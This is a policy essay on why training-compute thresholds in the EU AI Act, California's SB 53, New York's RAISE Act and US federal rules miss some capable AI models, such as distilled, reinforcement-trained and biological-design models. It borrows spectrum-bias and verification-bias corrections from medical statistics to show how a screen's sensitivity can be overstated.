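# AI models that training-compute screens cannot flag

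## Training-compute screens and what they count

A training-compute screen is a legal rule that singles out an AI model for closer scrutiny when the amount of arithmetic used to train it exceeds a set threshold. Lawmakers state the threshold in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals, and the threshold refers to the total number of operations, not operations per second. The European Union and California have such screens in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the United States had a federal one under an executive order from October 2023 to January 2025.

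The thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which only well-funded developers reach, so the duties mostly don't apply to small firms and universities. But a model can be capable or dangerous for reasons that total training compute doesn't measure. A small model can learn from a large one. A model can also gain ability from computation at the time of use, or from extra training that requires little computation. A narrow tool for biological design may need little computation at all. The extent to which a screen misses such models depends on which computation it counts.

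### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it is a poor assistant.

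Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model. Each reply still takes computation, known as inference compute.

For years, pre-training used nearly all of a model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that pre-training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its "educated guess" for fine-tuning the model on example answers is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% as much. Post-training's share has been growing since.

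### Estimating the count

For the common kind of language model, a dense transformer, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

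The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. For models that activate only part of the network for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

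Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, so the compute falls to about 2 × P × D, where D is now the number of tokens processed in use. Processing a thousand tokens with Llama 3 405B takes around 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so it would take some 47 billion exchanges of that length to match the compute used in pre-training. A popular model may well reach that number.

A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The method includes all the computation the chips did, whatever the training technique, so it cannot separate computation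 that a law counts from computation that it leaves out. It also fails when part of the work ran on somebody else's hardware.

For 23 models with estimates from both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A difference of this size is tolerable for a threshold set in powers of ten.

Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip, would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 18 days and the 10^26 threshold in about six months. Leading training runs usually last two to four months, so a developer that means to pass 10^26 FLOP generally needs a bigger cluster and knows this well in advance.

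### Why legislators chose this number

A large part of the appeal of training-compute screens is that they can be applied before a model exists to be tested. A firm has to book chips, power and money before training starts, and it can work out the total compute from those plans. Erben and colleagues judged that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross a threshold. After training, outsiders can check the figure by comparing the formula's result with the hardware records, and a cloud provider could in principle confirm how much compute its customer used without seeing the model's design. Firms with quite different designs also report in the same unit. And because compute costs money, a high threshold applies to firms that can afford compliance staff.

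There is good evidence that training compute tracks what models can do on average. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, in which models with larger training runs tended to predict text better. Compute also predicts average scores across many benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This is a problem for a safety law because a regulator may care far more about one particular ability than about the average. Erben and colleagues also report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have put more resources into post-training and into computation at the time of use.

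One argument for keeping training compute as a measure is that the alternatives are less available early and harder for outsiders to check. The European Commission takes a similar position. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it, for now, the most suitable basis for deciding which models count as general-purpose.

### Selecting first, judging afterwards

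An imperfect proxy is easier to defend if it is used only to choose which models get a closer look. The screen takes almost no effort to apply, while a proper evaluation of a frontier model takes specialists, time and access. So the screen selects models, and evaluators then judge whether they are dangerous and what their developers should do about it. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold this way, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought 10^25 already caught too many, including previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, and proposed raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that the regulator could focus its limited capacity on the frontier.

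The EU AI Act comes closest to a full two-stage procedure. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which places it in the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The provider must estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, since later training can raise it above the threshold.

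The provider may argue in its notification that its model is less capable than the compute count suggests, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot succeed by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because safeguards are part of its duties and do not affect whether the model is in the class. Providers that remain in the class must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

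False alarms can therefore be corrected, because providers have a strong incentive to contest them. Misses are harder to correct. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But it must act on its own initiative or on an alert from its scientific panel, so someone must first notice the model that the screen missed.

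California and New York leave most of the risk assessment to developers. Their laws use the same language to require the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and to require developers to release each new frontier model with a report that includes summaries of those assessments. Both states define a frontier model by its generality and its compute. Under California's definition, regardless of its capabilities, a general-purpose model is not a frontier model if its compute is at or below 10^26 operations.

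### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Models in scope | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose AI models | "Cumulative" compute; recital 111 names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Foundation models: broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | The original training run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
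| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Foundation models, in similar terms | Computing power used to train the model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Any model, with a lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing power used to train the model | Revoked January 2025 |

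The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, and developers' duties under the state laws also depend on revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a tier of "large" frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who carry the heavier duties. California uses the same figure. A firm with lower revenue that trained a model past 10^26 operations would face only the lighter duties in either state. New York's March amendment brought the Act closer to California's law and removed a clause on models distilled from larger ones.

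A screen's scope can exclude a model regardless of its training compute. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model built only to play chess or forecast the weather falls outside this definition, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The criterion is indicative, so a broadly competent model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose.

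### What "cumulative" takes in

The AI Act does not fully specify what "cumulative" training compute covers. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends it to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". In July 2025, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly updates the parameters, as well as the generation of private synthetic data, meaning model-produced training examples that the public cannot obtain. If a provider merges several trained models into one, the total includes the compute used to train each of them. Every operation counts equally, regardless of numerical precision.

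Providers may exclude safety tests and other diagnostics from the compute count, since these do not make the model more capable. They may also exclude failed experiments and exploratory research that only teach the staff something. The compute used to generate publicly downloadable synthetic data does not count either, because a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public text. Providers may also leave out the original training of a teacher model used in distillation and of the reward models used in reinforcement learning.

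Erben and colleagues had started from a narrower definition. They count computation if it updates the final parameters directly, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. They tested this definition on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained only on games against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Their definition includes the search because the moves' value for training depended on how well the program played at the time. The Commission's rule would also include it. The two approaches differ on reusable synthetic data, which Erben and colleagues would exclude, though they concede that recital 111 names it.

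Providers may use any estimation method if they document their assumptions and, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A stricter margin would have been hard to meet, because 30% is about the average gap between the formula and the hardware method. With this margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, may really have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. Even a stricter margin would not bring in a model trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

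The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and review them as practice develops. In late August 2026, its page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 text.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three proposals for a new federal AI regime, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations for advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.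 The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal deployment.

With a second stage that strong, it would matter a good deal which models enter it. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the bills but give no compute threshold for any of them. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, tied its requirements to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, so its present scope can't be inferred from that version.

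The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is an obvious input to limit. If a rule also used the compute count to cap development, companies could still add unlimited amounts of any operation that the definition of training compute leaves out.

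## Structural misses and other ways a threshold fails

Leaving operations out of a compute count does little harm if they have little effect on the model. But if they have a large effect, two models can have the same count and very different abilities, and a regulator who knows only the count can't tell them apart. A structural miss is a model of concern that a screen cannot flag because the quantity it counts leaves out what makes the model capable or dangerous. A model is "of concern" here if a regulator who knew everything about it would want it evaluated.

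### The argument

1. A compute screen responds only to counted training compute.
2. A model's capability or danger also depends on inputs outside the count.
3. Those inputs can rise while the count stays under the threshold.
4. So a screen can fail to flag a model of concern, however accurately the developer reports the count.

A compute screen responds only to the count of training compute, though laws may add other routes, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model. Few dispute that inputs outside the count also matter. The Commission's guidelines let a provider leave out the training of a teacher model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate computation at the time of use, no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference. Models with the same count can also differ in how dangerous they are. In *On the Limitations of Compute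 Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) gives the example of two such models, only one of which has had safety training.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the uncounted inputs can increase without more training compute. If only very large models could benefit from them, the screen would still catch the models that matter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, lean towards this view. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. But developers improve their largest models too, and some of the techniques work better on large models. Heim and Koessler therefore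 expect the ranking to hold, and think a small model is unlikely to "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones. They suggest that regulators account for these improvements when setting the threshold, perhaps with a safety buffer of about a factor of ten.

This reply works if all developers apply similar improvements. It is weaker if one model gets a large benefit that its peers don't, as when a small model learns from a much stronger one. It also assumed that post-training used little compute, at most about 14% of pre-training compute for the language models its proponents knew of. In a 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported that compute for training models to reason was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

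The word "cannot" in the definition applies only to thresholds that separate some models from others, since a threshold of zero would flag every model. The argument also shows only that structural misses are possible. We need evidence about particular kinds of model to know how often they occur.

### Efficiency gains

A threshold can also fail because training methods have improved since lawmakers chose it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe performance with a simple function:

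p = f(b)

Here b is the compute budget and p is the model's performance. The function f stands for algorithmic efficiency, which improves over time, so the same budget gives a better model each year. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, according to one cited estimate. If the same rate applied to language models, an ability level that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later.

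A regulator can deal with this by lowering the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler point out that these developments have different effects. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, while cheaper hardware only lets more developers afford that compute.

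The drawback of lowering the threshold is that it brings in more developers, many of them small. Even a fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of covered models is a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

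A structural miss needs a second variable in the function:

p = f(b, u)

where u stands for whatever affects performance but is not in the count. Suppose a developer teaches a small model from a strong one, using 10^23 FLOP of counted compute. A threshold low enough to flag this student would also flag every ordinary model trained with the same amount. In the EU, 10^23 FLOP is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at all, so almost every general-purpose model would land in the class meant for the most advanced ones. The screen would catch the student only by ceasing to select.

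The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers make the same distinction. They think policymakers could keep up by periodically updating the threshold if the only change were progress in pre-training algorithms, but that this probably won't be enough because the training process itself is changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, likewise recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change its value.

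The boundary between structural misses and other failures blurs when one developer has an efficient method that others lack. Its models are more capable than others with the same compute count, much as if they had some uncounted input. The difference from an uncounted input appears once competitors adopt the method, because a lower threshold then sorts new models properly again.

### Estimation error and false reporting

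Some models escape because a developer makes an honest mistake in counting training compute. The EU's 30% margin allows for such errors, and the remedy is better records or an earlier duty to notify. If providers had to notify from a reported 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for instance, an error within the margin could no longer keep a model that was really above 10^25 from being notified. Better measurement would not catch a structural miss, because the model's true compute is under the threshold.

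Developers may also lie about how much compute they used, or fail to disclose a training run. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and the United States relied on figures that developers reported and had no independent technical way to check them. Auditors, cloud providers' records and perhaps counters built into chips could help.

Ansari lists distillation with inaccurate and undisclosed figures as something regulators can't verify. It seems better to treat distillation separately, because a developer can distil a model and still report the student's compute correctly. An auditor who checked every chip would find nothing wrong with the figure. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion elsewhere, arguing that evaluations of what models can do must eventually supplement controls tied only to training compute.

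### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model performed close to the best of its day, and many people took it as proof that compute thresholds don't work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the company's figure for V3's training compute, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, alongside an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. V3's compute was about a third of the EU threshold and less than a sixth of the GPT-4 estimate.

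Most of this was efficiency. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. By DeepSeek's published figures, it has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the active parameters times the tokens gives the 3.3 × 10^24. If every parameter had been active for every token, the same formula would have given about 6 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. The saving came from how DeepSeek did the pre-training, and the count includes all the operations that remained. DeepSeek also published its methods, so other developers could adopt them. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have flagged V3 and would keep flagging new models trained the same way.

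R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 by reinforcement learning, is a stronger example of a structural miss. A policy brief by the think tank Bruegel notes that R1 reached the top five on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. For R1-Zero, an experimental version, the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers put the reinforcement learning at about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute and call the gains "transformative". Adding a fifth to V3's total gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU rule counts these extra operations the same as any others, whatever kind of training they are used for, so the total hardly changes even though the model's abilities change a great deal.

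In early 2025, DeepSeek's success led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. A lower threshold would be a sensible response to V3. It would be less useful for R1, since a model trained with the same total compute but no reinforcement learning could be much weaker.

### Merged models and larger systems

Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them, which takes almost no computation. A screen that counted only this last step would structurally miss the merged model, however much compute had gone into training the parent models. The Commission's rule adds the parents' training compute, so merging two separately trained parents of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Whether a merged model is a structural miss therefore depends on which compute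 the law counts. If the parents came from other companies and the provider can't find out how they were trained, the remaining problem is estimating their training compute.

Some AI systems use several models together or in sequence. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, warns that adding up the models' training compute may overstate the risk of such a system, while counting each model separately may understate it.

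A model inside a larger software system is harder to classify. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers give the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic connects its Claude model to external tools and databases. This makes the model a much more capable programmer without changing its parameters or training compute. Suppose such a system were dangerous and the model in it were below the threshold. If the tools are ordinary ones that any competent user could add, it seems right to count what the model can do with them as part of its capability. The model is then of concern, and the screen's failure to flag it is a structural miss.

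If the danger comes from something few people have, such as a private database, the model on its own may be no cause for concern. The same is true of each model in a chain of weak models that is dangerous only as a whole. In both cases the law applies to the wrong object, and a better way of counting compute for single models wouldn't help. This matters in the EU because lawmakers first designed the AI Act around systems and their uses, and added the separate regime for general-purpose models during the legislative process, according to the think tank CERRE (2025).

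### Hooker's critique and the initial-filter defence

Hooker was head of Cohere's research lab when she published her essay in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She expected that as small models improved, some models that ought to be audited would fall below the threshold and escape auditing.

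Much of her evidence concerns efficiency. On a public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23 8B, a model from her own lab, easily outperformed the much older BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. These comparisons sort models by size, which can differ from compute because a small model can train on a great many tokens. They show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that a threshold revised every year would fail.

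Hooker also describes techniques that can improve a model's performance at the time of use without adding to its training compute. A model can search a database for facts it never learned, read whole books that the user supplies, or generate many answers and keep the best. Hooker proposes a threshold that selects the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. A percentile deals with efficiency gains because the cut-off shifts as other models improve. Whether it catches structural misses depends on which measures the index includes, since a percentile of training compute alone would miss the same models as before.

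She also complained that the laws didn't say how to count training compute. A year later, the Commission's guidelines settled several of her questions, including how to treat averaged models and different levels of numerical precision.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to make it more capable, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They therefore want the threshold used only as an initial filter, and for that they prefer compute to capability tests, partly because compute is hard to reduce without making the model worse.

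Heim and Koessler say that claim holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. A structural miss arises when the developer changes something other than compute. Defending the threshold as a filter works much better for false alarms than for misses, because evaluators never examine a dangerous model that the filter doesn't flag. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and say that other rules partly cover them.

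### Does the frontier come first?

The filter defence therefore needs a reason to think that missed models matter less. The usual reason is that new capabilities appear first in the largest training runs, which Pilz and colleagues derive from their model of efficiency. In that model, a better algorithm lets a small developer reach a level of performance that was once too expensive (the "access effect") and lets the largest developer reach a higher level than before (the "performance effect"). If everyone gets the improvement, the largest developer stays ahead, and it has historically also increased its spending faster than the others. A large developer will therefore probably have produced a given dangerous capability before a small one can.

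On one view, a missed model mostly repeats what a screened model could already do, and society has had some time to prepare. The record up to 2024 fits this view well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even though smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers had doubts about the metric but still expected frontier capabilities to arise at the top of compute spending. V3, for example, came well after GPT-4 and did little that larger models couldn't.

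This is a good reason to examine the largest models first, but a weaker reason to ignore the others, because the law may not have screened the first model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. That is above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 in the American state laws, so if the estimate is right, the state screens would miss a frontier model of that kind. A developer might also keep its largest model in-house and release only a smaller one taught by it.

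A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can monitor its customers, protect the parameters against theft and train the model to refuse certain requests. These safeguards don't carry over to another company's model with the same capability. If that company publishes its parameters, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1, anyone can run the model without monitoring, and nobody can recall it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread, and they value the large developers' lead because it leaves time to build defences.

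Structural misses can shorten that warning time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, it takes about two and a half years to fall to a tenth. A developer that can train its model on a larger model's outputs doesn't have to wait for those improvements. Even a long warning may help little where attack is much easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues think could be true of biotechnology.

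The assumption that danger rises with general capability is also less reliable in biology. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools. These tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, the quality of their data matters much more, and researchers have not established how their abilities grow with compute. Such a tool could be the first model to have a particular dangerous ability, in which case screening larger models would not have revealed the danger earlier.

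## Spectrum bias and verification bias in compute screening

Medical researchers judge a test mainly by two rates. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. For a compute screen, sensitivity is the share of models of concern that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of all other models that it does not flag. Structural misses lower the sensitivity, but it is hard to say by how much. There seems to be no published estimate of sensitivity for any compute threshold, and a regulator that calculated one from its own records could easily get a figure that is far too high.

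Medical statisticians have known for decades about two errors that would inflate a screen's measured accuracy. Spectrum bias is the error of assuming that a test will be as accurate in a population with a different mix of cases. Verification bias arises when mainly the people who test positive are checked for the disease.

Some writing on AI policy uses similar ideas. Heim and Koessler note that a high threshold may be "underinclusive". *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models "test sensitivity", the rate at which tests detect that a system has reached a given level of danger, but it does so for evaluations that come after a screen, not for the screen itself. No published work appears to have applied spectrum bias or verification bias, both long-established statistical concepts, to compute thresholds.

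### Spectrum bias in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a test can look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of people. A study that compares the obviously ill with the obviously well leaves out the doubtful cases, which are the ones a doctor needs the test for. They thought avoiding such mistakes might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusionment over two tests, one of which measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein linked to bowel cancer.

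A study of urine dipsticks shows how large the effect can be. Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied 366 adults at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors wanted to diagnose or rule out a urinary tract infection. The doctors recorded how likely they thought an infection was before any results came back, and a laboratory culture then determined who was infected. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients to whom the doctors had given a better than even chance of infection, but only 56% among the other 259. The same dipstick would have a sensitivity of 74% at a clinic where half of the infected patients came from each group.

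Each figure may be correct for its own group. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, therefore proposed calling such differences a "spectrum effect" and recommended separate estimates for separate groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, also prefer that name, because the variation is a real feature of how tests work. They add that the 1978 paper never used the words "spectrum bias". It still seems useful to keep "bias" for the mistake of quoting 92% to a clinic whose patients have few symptoms.

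Usher-Smith and colleagues trace much of the variation to people near the cut-off. Most diseases range gradually from clearly absent to clearly present, and a small measurement error changes the result only for someone near the cut-off. A test therefore makes more mistakes in a population with many borderline cases. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in a study comparing infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the general population. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the hospital study's figures and a 50% chance by the general population's.

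### A changing mix of models

Compute screens have borderline cases too. Under the EU rule, a dangerous model trained in the conventional way with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall just below the threshold. A study that compared only famous flagship models with small hobby projects would include few such models, so the screen would appear very accurate. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe the same problem with a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where nearly every woman is either definitely pregnant or very likely not.

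The larger differences, though, are between kinds of model. A small model taught by a large one may be a hundredfold below the threshold, so it isn't a borderline case at all. If *k* stands for a class of model, the overall sensitivity is

Se = Σ (w_k × Se_k)

Here w_k is the share of all dangerous models that belong to class *k*, and Se_k is the share of the dangerous models in that class that the screen flags. ("Dangerous" is short for "of concern" from here on.)

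Suppose that a regulator tests its screen only on conventionally trained models and finds a sensitivity of 95% (an invented figure). Some years later, only some of the dangerous models are conventionally trained.

| Class of model | Share of dangerous models | Sensitivity in the class | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained | 40% | 95% | 38 points |
| Distilled from a larger model | 25% | 0% | 0 points |
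| Reliant on inference compute | 15% | 20% | 3 points |
| Improved by cheap post-training | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| Biological design tools | 10% | 0% | 0 points |
| All classes | 100% | | 44% |

The screen now catches 44% of dangerous models, although the rate for each class has not changed. The regulator's original study was accurate for the models it covered, but if the regulator still quotes 95%, it is quoting more than twice the current rate.

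Better record-keeping or a small change in the threshold would do little to raise the share of dangerous models that the screen catches. Even if it caught every conventionally trained one, that share would rise only from 44% to 46%. For every ten percentage points of dangerous models that shift from conventional training to distillation, the share caught falls by 9.5 points.

The weights in the formula are shares of the dangerous models, which can be very different from shares of all models. If hardly any distilled models were dangerous, they would barely affect the screen's sensitivity, even if they made up most of what developers release. To know the weights, a regulator has to know how many dangerous models each class contains, including those the screen did not flag. Setting a class's rate to zero assumes that every dangerous model in it falls below the threshold, because the screen would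 flag a distilled model trained with enough counted compute like any other.

A regulator could raise the class rates by lowering the threshold a long way, but this would greatly reduce specificity. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with the compute used by ordinary business and academic projects. The two overlap so much that limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt many harmless projects. A malicious user could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content with the compute of a single academic experiment. The study concerns limits on access to compute, but the same trade-off applies to a screen.

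### Verification bias in medicine

The examples so far have assumed that somebody knows which cases are positive. In medicine, finding out may require surgery or an expensive scan, and doctors are reluctant to order either for a patient whose first test was negative. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, showed that leaving the unchecked patients out of the calculation can seriously distort a test's apparent accuracy. They also gave a correction that requires an assumption about how doctors chose the patients to check.

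Their method takes the disease rate among the checked negatives and applies it to all the negatives, and does the same for the positives:

Se = (n₁ × d₁/v₁) / (n₁ × d₁/v₁ + n₀ × d₀/v₀)

In this formula, n₁ is the number of people who tested positive, v₁ is the number of those people whom doctors checked with the reference test, and d₁ is the number of those checked who had the disease. n₀, v₀ and d₀ are the same counts for people who tested negative.

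Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Of these, 471 went on to have angiography, the invasive examination that settles the diagnosis. Doctors checked 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and found the disease in 195. They checked 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan and found it in 5. Among checked patients, the scan caught 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5%. The correction scales these counts up to all patients with the same scan result, giving about 650 cases caught and 144 missed. Each of the five known misses represents nearly thirty in the full group, so the sensitivity falls to 82%.

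### Evaluating mainly the flagged models

The EU AI Act produces records with the same gap, since only providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them. A regulator will therefore know a good deal about flagged models but little about unflagged models, unless someone evaluates the latter for another reason.

In a second invented example, a screen covers 200 models and flags 40. Evaluators examine all 40 and find that 20 are dangerous. Of the 160 unflagged models they examine ten, and one proves dangerous. Among the examined models, the screen has caught 20 of 21 dangerous ones, or 95%. But if one in ten of the unflagged models is dangerous, there are about 16 of them:

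Se = (40 × 20/40) / (40 × 20/40 + 160 × 1/10) = 20/36 ≈ 56%

The correction lowers sensitivity but raises specificity. The evaluators found 29 harmless models, of which the screen had left only nine unflagged, a specificity of 31%. After the correction, there are 164 harmless models, of which the screen left about 144 unflagged, a specificity of 88%. A regulator using the uncorrected figures might well decide to raise the threshold, because the screen appears to catch almost everything and raise far too many false alarms. On the corrected figures, raising the threshold looks like a bad idea.

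The 56% estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single dangerous model. The formula would have given 100% if none of the ten models had been dangerous, and 38% if two had been. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this instability in published medical research. One study of a swab test for cervical cancer had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no missed cases among the 122 participants doctors had checked. A single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as there usually are in a good screening programme.

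*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) provides formulas, developed for medical records, that can be used to estimate the uncertainty in the AI example. They give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 89% around the 56% estimate. If none of the ten models had been dangerous, the interval would be about 30% to 100%. Both intervals assume that the evaluators drew the ten models at random.

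### How evaluators choose the unflagged models

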